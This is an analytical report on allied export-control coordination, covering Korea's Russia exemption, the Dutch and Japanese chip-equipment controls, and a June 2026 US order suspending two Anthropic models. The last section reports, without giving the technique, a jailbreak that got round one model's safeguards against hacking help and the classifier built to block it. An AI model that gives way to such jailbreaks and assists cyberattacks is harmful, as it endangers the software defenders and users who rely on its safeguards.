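*S.Korea exempt from US export control list on Russia* (Lee 2022, *KED Global*) reports that the Korean ministry attributed the exemption to Washington finding Korea's controls "well-aligned" with international standards. Since American officials had been asking for stricter controls a day earlier, the promise of new ones must have strongly influenced the decision.

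From 4 March the sensor company no longer needed a licence from BIS for sensors made in Korea and had to ask its own trade ministry instead. If the sensor was on the international lists, the ministry would stop the sale under the policy of 28 February. If it was only on the wider American list, it would come under the additional controls that Seoul had promised. The company would still need American permission to re-export any controlled parts made in the United States.

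The company loses its Russian customer whether or not Seoul joins the controls. But if Seoul joins, the company no longer has to trace American software through its production line or explain its business to a foreign agency, and Korean officials keep authority over Korean exports. These advantages probably appealed strongly to a government that had imposed no sanctions on Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. If Seoul had stayed out, its exporters would have lost many of the same sales under American law.

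### Five percent or fifty

The United States needed partners because it sold Russia little. Rozman Kendler said that about 5 percent of Russia's imports came from the United States and roughly 50 percent from the coalition as a whole.

These are shares of all imports, including food, clothes and other goods that the controls did not cover, so they are only a rough guide to the shares for advanced technology. President Biden gave a similar estimate for high-tech goods, saying that the United States and its partners would cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports. The White House estimated that the controls would affect more than $50 billion in key inputs.

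By late March, American exports of the newly controlled items to Russia had fallen 99 percent by value from a year earlier. EU exports of all goods to Russia fell by about 70 percent, a Commission official told Takayama's sources. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different goods. The drop in European exports was still the larger loss for Russia, since European firms had sold it several times as much as American firms had.

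Washington could have applied the foreign direct product rule to every country instead of relying on partners. That would have covered far more than 5 percent of Russia's imports on paper, but American officials would have had to police shipments from Hamburg or Busan without help from German or Korean customs. Wolf called such controls "extraordinarily difficult to enforce" when they cover basic commercial goods made in countries that do not regulate those goods.

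Some firms withdrew from Russia without waiting for their governments. Intel, AMD and Nvidia stopped shipments, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google stopped offering their cloud services there, according to Takayama. TSMC also left the Russian market, although Taiwan was not among the 33 partners. Rozman Kendler said its exit had cut off a Russian designer of processors for military and intelligence systems. In cases like these, the effect of the law is hard to separate from that of public outrage, because both gave companies a reason to leave at the same time.

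About half of Russia's imports came from outside the coalition, and China was the most important of these suppliers. It had already overtaken Germany as the leading exporter to Russia in 2021, according to trade data that Boak cites.

### How fast it really was

The EU's two days cover only the ministers' approval of a text that officials had already drafted. The regulation took about ten weeks counting from the leaders' warning in mid-December. It took five months counting from the working group in Pittsburgh, but that group had a general brief and was not planning for an invasion. A fairer estimate for the United States and Europe is two to three months from serious planning to legal force. South Korea moved faster on its own account, but it could copy lists that others had finished.

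Without similar preparation in 2014, the EU took 135 days to adopt its first broad trade restrictions on Russia, from the annexation of Crimea on 18 March to 31 July. Ministers argued for months about how serious the seizure was and how much economic harm their own countries should accept to punish it. They agreed only after a Russian missile shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, most of them Dutch.

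In 2022 the EU amended its 2014 regulation instead of drafting a new law. The regulation already had definitions, licensing authorities and a list of military buyers, and the largest change to dual-use trade was to extend the ban from the Russian military to all other buyers in Russia. The United States already had most of the technical descriptions because BIS had long controlled the extra items on its own for other purposes, and its partners adopted its list.

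The invasion was public and undeniable, which mattered at least as much as the drafting. Washington did not propose the freeze on the Russian central bank's foreign assets to allies in advance, because it feared Russia would move the money. Allies still agreed to the freeze within days, after seeing pictures of the bombing. A shock of that size can evidently produce agreement without months of talks, at least on a measure that is simple to describe. Export controls are harder to improvise, because someone has to write hundreds of technical entries and customs officers have to be able to apply them.

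The low cost of the export controls also helped governments agree on them quickly. Russia bought only about 4 percent of the EU's goods exports in 2021, and an even smaller share of US and Japanese exports. Energy was much more expensive to give up. By mid-March, EU countries had paid Russia more than €13 billion for oil, gas and coal since the invasion, according to economists whom Boak cites. The EU did not agree to ban seaborne Russian crude until June, and the ban started on 5 December, 284 days after the invasion. The same governments were responding to the same war under the same sanctions law, so the difference in speed must be due largely to cost. Controls that followed an AI acceleration warning would affect a much larger market than Russia's.

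### Goods that still reached Russia

The early reports were encouraging. Borman said in late March that he had seen no compliance problems in Asia. Takayama, writing in June, found no clear sign of backfilling and thought Chinese firms were holding back because they valued Western markets and feared American penalties. The Ukrainian government reported that two large Russian tank plants had stopped work for lack of foreign parts.

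The US government was already looking at intermediaries, though. On 9 March, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Further Imposition of Sanctions Against Russia With the Addition of Certain Entities* (2022), which added 91 organisations to the Entity List, including some in Kazakhstan and Singapore.

Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found in early 2023 that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had jumped after the invasion, especially for goods that exporters could no longer send to Russia. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods could be sent on to Russia with few checks. China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates became larger routes for electronics.

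The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated in January 2024 that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported about $8.8 billion of the goods most important on the battlefield, only about 10 percent less than before the controls. Imports had dropped steeply in the spring of 2022, then recovered as Russian buyers found new suppliers. Companies headquartered in coalition countries made more than two-fifths of these goods, often in factories elsewhere. The controls had not cut off supply, but they probably did more damage to Russia than the estimate suggests, because buyers had to pay intermediaries and could not always get the exact part they wanted.

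Diversion was often simple. A distributor in a country without controls would order ordinary chips from a wholesaler, sometimes one several steps removed from the manufacturer, and sell them to a Russian buyer. The first sale might be legal. Wolf also pointed out that many of the Western chips found in Russian weapons had been shipped lawfully before the invasion. Officials could not track every chip, because hundreds of billions were in circulation and the controls covered processors as slow as 25 megahertz.

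Enforcement also lagged behind the drafting of the rules. Wolf said most allied countries left export controls to customs officers trained mainly to check imports, and he knew of no standing arrangement for allied enforcement officials to share information. The allies' lists of banned buyers also differed. He wanted governments to give the agencies many times their existing budgets and to put investigators inside the offices that issue licences, as the United States does. Wolf was a lawyer who advised exporters, so he was asking for tougher treatment of his own clients' industry, but he argued that it would protect honest firms from competitors who cheated.

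In 2023 the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan responded with a shared list of the goods that mattered most, the Common High Priority List. They based it largely on parts that Ukrainians had found in Russian missiles, drones and other weapons. By February 2024 it had 50 entries, with four types of integrated circuit in the top tier.

Each entry is a customs code, the number that traders everywhere put on shipping papers. Export-control classifications are much more precise, but a customs officer in Kazakhstan or a bank in Dubai has no reason to know them. With customs codes, allied diplomats could ask a government outside the coalition to watch 50 kinds of goods instead of thousands. Banks could question payments, and exporters could look harder at a new customer who suddenly placed large orders. From March 2024 the EU also required its exporters to include a clause in many contracts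 for such goods forbidding the buyer to resell them to Russia.

Customs codes are broad, so the list also catches a lot of legitimate trade, and a dishonest shipper can declare the wrong code. Three years after the invasion, Britain's Department for Business and Trade was still warning exporters in *NTE 2025/03* (2025) that Russia "continues to procure Western military, dual-use, and other critical goods through third countries".

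Advanced AI chips should be easier to watch than the cheap parts in a Russian drone, because far fewer firms make them and a useful cluster needs hundreds or thousands in one place. But they are also worth far more to a smuggler. The allies wrote their controls on Russia within about three months, but took at least another year to agree on which goods customs officers should look for first. A coalition controlling AI chips could draw up its own list of priority goods, and decide who would share customs data with whom, before the first rule took effect.

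## How the Dutch and Japanese chip-equipment controls took most of a year

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Japan's controls took effect 289 days later and the Dutch ones 329 days later. Only three governments had to agree, compared with 38 in the coalition against Russia. But no invasion had pushed them to act, and China bought far more of their machines than Russia ever had. Allies would probably face similar conditions after an AI acceleration warning, so this case is a closer precedent than the Russia controls.

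### Where the time went

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied to equipment from 7 October, to Americans who helped Chinese factories make advanced chips from 12 October, and to AI chips from 21 October. The bureau took public comments only afterwards, citing the "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions".

Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement with the Americans in Washington on 27 January 2023, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023). That day, the White House confirmed only that talks were under way. The date given below for the Japanese draft comes from a law firm briefing, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). The other dates below come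 from official texts.

| Step | Date | Days after the US rule |
|---|---|---|
| US equipment controls take effect | 7 October 2022 | 0 |
| The three governments reach an understanding | 27 January 2023 | 112 |
| Dutch minister announces controls to parliament | 8 March 2023 | 152 |
| Japan publishes a draft for comment | 31 March 2023 | 175 |
| Japan issues the final text | 23 May 2023 | 228 |
| The Netherlands publishes the final text | 30 June 2023 | 266 |
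| Japanese controls take effect | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| Dutch controls take effect | 1 September 2023 | 329 |

METI's official summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), gives the dates of Japan's final text and its entry into force. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) gives all three Dutch dates.

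Most of the delay came after the understanding, when Japan needed another 177 days and the Netherlands another 217. In each case, about two months of that was notice to exporters between the final text and its entry into force. The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), says that the government was observing its usual minimum notice period. Without any notice, the whole process would still have taken 228 days for Japan and 266 for the Netherlands, or about seven and a half to nine months. The Dutch government took 114 days to publish the text after announcing the controls, although the minister could issue them without a vote in parliament.

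The diplomacy also took longer than the 112 days. The Commerce Department had "briefed and consulted" close allies before it acted, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). On the last day of the talks, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said they had already been going on for a long time.

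### Why Washington moved first and alone

CSIS gives two reasons for not waiting. Chinese chip companies were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, so every month of talks would have let them install more American machines. The Biden administration also wanted to show the Dutch and Japanese that it was willing to bear the same costs it was asking them to bear.

By acting alone, Washington exposed American toolmakers to backfilling, in which Dutch and Japanese rivals take the sales that American companies give up. The former trade official Clete Willems told a House committee on 7 February 2023 that the controls had "many positive elements" but that Washington should have coordinated their release better. WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules* quotes him complaining that Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested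 the rule would help their business in China, while American companies expected serious harm. Those remarks explain why American firms were angry, but they are not evidence that backfilling had begun, and a toolmaker could not have developed a new product line in 112 days.

In December 2022, during the talks, Washington put the Chinese lithography company SMEE on the Entity List. This probably made agreement easier, because with less access to foreign components, SMEE was less likely to win the customers that ASML and Nikon would have to give up. CSIS thinks the listing helped persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to join.

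By moving first, the United States risked acting alone, but both allies did adopt controls. No one can know whether they would have done so if the United States had waited. Moving first stopped the American sales at once, but it also gave Chinese buyers almost a year's notice that the Dutch and Japanese might follow.

### An understanding with no published text

Some officials told CSIS that the talks had produced an "understanding" rather than a deal, because some details were still unsettled. None of the three governments published a text. Before the talks ended, Rutte had warned that "it is questionable if this will be made very visible", Bloomberg reported. White House spokesman John Kirby thanked the Dutch and Japanese officials for coming to Washington but would not say whether they had agreed on anything, the Associated Press reported (Durbin and Madhani, 2023, *Biden’s huge computer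 chips campaign against China*).

Fear of Chinese retaliation was the main reason for the silence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) cites a source who said retaliation worried both allies, whose companies did business in China. For similar reasons, each government wrote its own rules instead of adopting the American ones. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, could therefore tell reporters on 31 March that Japan was neither following the United States nor aiming at any particular country. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control association, summarizes his answers in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023).

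An informal arrangement was also easier to approve at home, because a treaty would have needed parliament's consent and Rutte's coalition had a thin majority. The government imposed the controls under its existing powers, although ASML had believed they would need new Dutch laws.

The secrecy caused problems for companies. ASML said two days after the talks that it knew no details of the agreement or how it would affect its business. Chinese customers knew even less, and a buyer who expects a ban but doesn't know which machines it will cover has good reason to order all of them early. Without a text, outsiders also found it hard to judge later whether the allies had done everything they promised.

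Silence did not prevent retaliation either. China protested to the Dutch government soon after the Dutch announcement in March, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. In July, shortly before the Japanese controls started, China announced that it would restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. A report on the Japanese news site Nordot described this as apparent retaliation for the American restrictions. China might have reacted more harshly to a public signing ceremony, but the allies could not hide the controls once they had to publish their rules.

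### Which machines the three rules covered

The three governments restricted different machines because their companies made different ones. The American list of October 2022 covered 11 types of equipment, mainly for deposition, and no lithography machines. Japan added 23 types, raising the number of chip-equipment categories it controlled from 10 to 33. The Dutch list was much shorter and covered mostly lithography and a few kinds of deposition.

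CISTEC compared the Japanese draft with the American list and found that a single Japanese entry covered at least 95 percent of the American one. Japan's other ten entries for deposition equipment had no counterpart on the American list, so Japan had done considerably more than promise not to replace American sales. The United States followed Japan in October 2023, when it added many similar entries to its own list.

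Lithography machines are harder to classify, because officials had to find a measurement that separated those they wanted to stop from those they were willing to sell. The Wassenaar list already used minimum resolvable feature size, which estimates the smallest pattern a machine can print:

minimum feature size = wavelength of the light × K ÷ numerical aperture

The rule multiplies the wavelength of a machine's light by a constant, K, and divides by the numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. A machine is controlled if the result is 45 nanometres or less. An immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres and has a numerical aperture of about 1.35. With Wassenaar's K of 0.35, the result is 50 nanometres, so exporters did not need a licence. The Dutch and Japanese governments set K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres and brings the machine under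 control. An older "dry" machine uses the same light but has a numerical aperture of about 0.93, so its result is about 52 nanometres even with the lower K, and it remains uncontrolled.

The Dutch then narrowed their control with a second test based on overlay, which is how precisely a machine places one pattern on top of another. Factories without EUV machines can make advanced chips by exposing a single layer several times, but this only works if the patterns line up. The Dutch order covered immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. The Japanese entry, as Nakagawa and colleagues translate it, had no overlay test. Under the rules as written, Nikon therefore needed a Japanese licence for any immersion machine, while ASML, the much larger supplier, needed a Dutch one only for its newer models.

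| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines listed | 11 types, mainly for deposition | 23 types: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for cleaning, 3 for etching, 1 for heat treatment, 1 for inspection | Newer immersion lithography, three types of deposition, protective films for EUV masks and the machines that make them |
| Unlisted machines for advanced Chinese factories | Licence needed | No equivalent control | No equivalent control |
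| China named | Yes | No; all destinations | No; all destinations outside the EU |
| How officials decide | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories; case by case for many foreign-owned ones | Case by case | Case by case |
| Parts and help | Licence for parts sent to advanced factories and for much support by Americans | Licence for related technology; no rule for Japanese citizens living abroad | Licence for specially designed parts, software and technology; few limits on services |

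Although the Japanese rule was neutrally worded, exports to China still faced stricter licensing than exports to Japan's allies. A Japanese company with good internal controls can get a bulk licence, which covers many shipments. For the new items, the two easiest kinds of bulk licence are available for favoured destinations such as the United States, but not for China. An exporter to China can get a bulk licence only for an established customer, and must otherwise apply for each sale. Nishimura said about 160 countries were in the same position as China. He stressed that the measure was not an embargo and that Japan could approve sales with no military risk.

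The Dutch government also insisted that it was not banning exports, but according to JD Supra's briefing, it was expected to refuse licences for the listed machines to China. If it did, the Dutch and American policies on those machines would have differed little in practice for exporters. The larger difference was in unlisted machines. An American company needed a licence to supply one to a Chinese factory making 14-nanometre chips, while a Dutch or Japanese competitor often did not.

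These controls involved few licence applications. The Dutch government expected 24 at the start and about 20 a year afterwards. The US Bureau of Industry and Security expected 50 extra applications a year for the listed machines and another 25 under the end-use control on chip factories. Dutch or Japanese officials could therefore have examined every sale closely, provided they had the technical staff. A lack of licensing capacity doesn't convincingly explain a year's delay.

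Servicing remained the most obvious gap. Dutch engineers could usually still maintain machines in advanced Chinese factories if they brought no controlled parts, software or technical documents. The gap was wider in Japan. According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, Japan did not restrict its citizens living and working abroad, or generally control the re-export of a machine that had left Japan under licence. METI decided case by case whether to ask the exporter to report a re-export.

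### What Chinese factories bought in the meantime

ASML's sales to China rose sharply while the Dutch rules were pending. China's share of the company's sales of new machines grew from 8 percent (about €0.4 billion) in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent (about €2.4 billion) in the third. According to its annual reports, ASML's total sales to China, including servicing, were about €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024.

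ASML could keep shipping the listed machines to Chinese customers after the Dutch rules took effect on 1 September, because it had obtained licences to do so until the end of 2023. The Dutch government revoked part of one licence shortly before it expired, which affected a small number of customers. For most buyers, the control therefore began to restrict sales on 1 January 2024, 451 days after the American rule.

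China's share of revenue also rose at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to about 44 percent the following year. It reached about half in the April–June quarter of 2024, after the Japanese controls had been in force for almost a year.

Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML explained that it had delivered less than half of what Chinese customers ordered in the previous two years, because demand had exceeded its capacity. When customers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, it could fill the Chinese orders. Many of the machines were for older kinds of chips, which China was building factories to produce anyway.

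A rough calculation helps separate the two explanations. If ASML had repeated its 2022 sales to China in 2023 and 2024, it would have sold about €5.8 billion over the two years. It sold about €17.5 billion, or €11.7 billion more. Its sales to China in 2021 and 2022 came to about €5.6 billion. If those sales filled less than half of the orders, at least as much again was still undelivered. Delivering that backlog would leave up to about €6 billion of the increase for stockpiling and ordinary growth together. The estimate is crude, since customers may have cancelled some orders and may have placed others early because they already feared controls.

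Sales stayed high in the first half of 2024, when China took 49 percent of ASML's new machines in each quarter. By then Chinese factories could no longer get most of the listed machines, so they were largely buying models that the Dutch had left uncontrolled. These purchases could not have been a response to the 2023 rules alone, but they made sense for a factory that expected the next rules to cover more models. When allies tighten a control in steps, buyers have a reason to stockpile before each step.

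### The extensions of 2024 and 2025

In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing to ASML's older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, even those shipped from the Netherlands. The Dutch government took over these licensing decisions in September 2024 by raising its overlay limit from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres. The order, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), took effect the day after publication. According to its explanatory note, the government had involved the industry beforehand and skipped the usual notice to spare companies considerable disadvantages.

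In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, justified the extension by saying that technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting these machines, "especially in the current geopolitical context". The extension also helped ASML, which could apply to its own government instead of an American agency. The Dutch government expected only nine applications at first and five a year after that.

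In December 2024 the United States tried to cover what the allies' lists still missed. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists the main changes, including two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covered foreign-made chip equipment going to China, and the other covered a wider range of equipment going to certain listed companies. Washington exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, so the Dutch and Japanese governments kept the final decision on their own countries' shipments unless another American rule applied. Toolmakers in South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia came under the new rules.

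Six weeks later, on 15 January 2025, the Netherlands published another extension of its controls, effective 1 April. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) added more deposition tools, equipment that finds defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and software that improves the patterns on lithography masks. It also added any equipment designed to make a controlled lithography machine process at least 1 percent more wafers an hour. This closed part of the servicing gap, because customers could no longer buy an old machine and freely upgrade it. Whether ordinary repairs were restricted still depended on whether they needed controlled parts or technology.

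The EU adopted part of the Dutch list on 15 November 2025, more than three years after the American rule. According to Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025), the newer immersion machines moved to the common EU list, while the older ones, the inspection tools and the upgrades remained under Dutch control only. Whether a control is Dutch or EU-wide hardly matters for immersion machines, since ASML is their only European maker, but it matters more for tools that a company in another member state could also develop.

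### Dutch and Japanese caution, and the American complaint

The Dutch government wanted to keep sensitive machines away from foreign armed forces, but it also wanted to preserve Dutch technological leadership and avoid long-term strategic dependencies. ASML funds its research partly from its sales in China. Two days before the Washington understanding, Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, argued that controls would push China to develop the machines itself. "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there," he said. Wennink had a commercial interest in the argument, but the Dutch government could not dismiss it, because a Chinese competitor would eventually threaten ASML's position, which gave the Netherlands its leverage.

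Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister in 2023, said she had drafted the order as precisely as possible to avoid disrupting the world's chip supply. In Tokyo, Nishimura made a similar case for limited controls, saying companies expected only a small effect. He said Japan was also trying to add the new items to the Wassenaar list. Russia could veto the additions, so the effort was unlikely to succeed, but it let Japan present its rule as support for an international system rather than part of an American campaign.

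American critics thought the resulting controls were too weak. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The committee said differences between the American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese factories that American companies could not supply.

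The committee was right about the differences, which are clear in the published rules. Its total is weaker evidence that allies were the problem, because three of the five toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American. Applied Materials got about 45 percent of its revenue from China in the quarter to January 2024, a share close to Tokyo Electron's. The American companies, under the strictest of the three systems, evidently also had plenty of equipment they could legally sell. Much of the growth must therefore have come from equipment that all three governments had chosen to allow for older chips.

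The argument continues in Congress, where the MATCH bill of 2026 would force allies to align their rules. Chinese factories would keep the machines they already have, even if the rules aligned completely.

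## What happened when Washington restricted AI models without its allies in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models by sending one company a letter, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than at chips. The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls, by contrast, took most of a year, largely because three governments had to agree and then write their own rules.

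### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software against attack.

Within three days, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US administration that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a "frenzied process" among officials after that.

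Commerce's letter reached Anthropic on Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, which was 10:21 p.m. in London and Saturday morning in Tokyo. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It switched them off for all customers and left its older models running.

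| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce sends a second letter | No customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order | Everyone again from 1 July | US organisations approved on 26 June; talks continue about other partners, including foreign ones |

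Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of these dates. Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported the second letter in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

### A control that fits in one letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS can do this without publishing a rule, consulting anyone or giving notice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

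The letter was also secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. For the four days before that, allied governments had to rely on Anthropic's description of what the order covered or ask Washington. No ally could have adopted a matching control in that time.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the order's legal basis doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the order to people from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. BIS reasoned similarly in 2009, when it decided that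 renting out computing power fell outside its rules.

According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that a rival could collect enough answers to train its own model, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. But in a similar case, the regulations already let a company give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without this counting as an export, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct the source code. It is hard to see why the law would treat a model's answers more strictly. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted it seven days later, so the court had little time to rule while it was in force.

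The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the US government has shown it can turn off a leading AI model but has no standard for deciding when it should, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

### Why American customers lost the models too

The "deemed exports" rule in US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

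Suppose an Ohio hospital had built Fable 5 into its scheduling software. Every request would reach Anthropic from the hospital's server, under the hospital's account, so Anthropic could identify the hospital but not the nurse who typed the question or her citizenship. If she was a Philippine citizen on a work visa, answering her would break the order. The hospital could have checked its staff records and blocked some employees, but first it would have had to find every program that sent requests to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to do this, which would take a large employer weeks.

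Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Advance notice would have helped. The American rules on Russia in 2022, for example, gave foreign firms 30 days to work out which of their products were covered.

A rule based on country would have been easier still, because online services already block users by location. Commerce could have limited the order to the countries named in the regulation it cited. American customers would then have kept the models, and Britain would have had no reason to ask for an exemption. Commerce may have feared that Chinese or Russian users would connect through a third country, as many do now. Location checks do have that weakness, but nobody can apply a nationality rule to a shared service, so such a rule in effect bans the service.

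### What the government feared, and Anthropic's answer

The administration feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could misuse powerful models, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Officials believed the jailbreak could help someone build a cyber weapon.

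Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow and the software flaws it revealed minor. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over such a jailbreak, no company could release a new one, since nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute, with clear standards and technical evidence.

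When Anthropic later tested the reported technique on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order denied Chinese intelligence nothing from this technique that it could not get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, which also does not show what a broader jailbreak might have released. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so officials had some reason to worry about the next jailbreak even if this one was harmless.

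The two sides settled the matter between themselves. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised US agencies earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for their own tests. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox, an email-security company. An ally could reasonably share Padilla's concern, because none of Anthropic's promises gave allied governments a say in the next order.

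### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government, then in office, spent the weekend after the letter lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of that, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). The claim comes from one unnamed person, but it fits what followed. The partial release on 26 June went only to US organisations, and British users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, along with everyone else.

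Britain had a good claim to an exemption because its AI Security Institute, like the US government, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. South Korea had won its exemption from the Russia rules in 2022 by promising matching controls. But Britain had no comparable model of its own to control, and the June letter set no conditions that an ally could meet, so the usual bargaining over exemptions never began.

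The terms of the second letter must have been galling in London. They let the approved US organisations give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees, so a British engineer at an approved American company could use it to look for security flaws, but a British company could not.

*'Wake-up call': Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the continent saw the halt as a wake-up call. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) warned that if such blocks became frequent, British firms that build products on American models would always be a step behind. Stan thought the refusal strengthened the case for home-grown suppliers.

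These were arguments rather than purchases, and 18 days was too short for anyone to build an alternative. Switching to another American company would not have helped for long, because on the day of the partial release OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limiting it to vetted partners. A British or European developer would be harder for Washington to restrict, but it would still depend on chips subject to US export law, and a later agreement on restraint would have to cover one more company. If allies respond to orders like this one by paying for their own frontier models, they will make a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

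### The same letter in an acceleration

Commerce could act this quickly because one American company controlled access to both models and obeyed an order it disagreed with. Commerce could probably do the same to any other American developer, if the courts let it. The June order is therefore good evidence that Washington can end outside access to a model in hours, but much weaker evidence about a response to AI acceleration, because the order had nothing to do with acceleration.

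If AI systems were speeding up AI research, their most important use would be inside the companies that build them. Under the June letter, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use the models, but its American employees did not. To stop the research itself, Commerce would have to argue that an American engineer in California exports something by using her own employer's model, and export law can hardly support that argument.

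The episode also doesn't show how allies would behave under a lasting ban. Their companies lost two new models, one that few of them had ever had and Fable 5, which they had only had since 9 June. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8. A year without any American model would hurt them far more. They might retaliate, or they might accept the loss if Washington had convinced them of the danger. In June they had little evidence to judge by, since even Anthropic had none in writing when it shut the models down.

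The June restrictions damaged close allies' expectation that they would be told first or treated differently. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that Anthropic and the US government were working on a policy framework for future cases. If that framework also gave allies even a day's notice, they could warn hospitals and banks before a model became unavailable.

### Warnings that allies issued together

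On 22 June, ten days after the letter and with the order still in force, the United States joined four allies in a public statement on the same danger. The heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the intelligence partners known as the Five Eyes, signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

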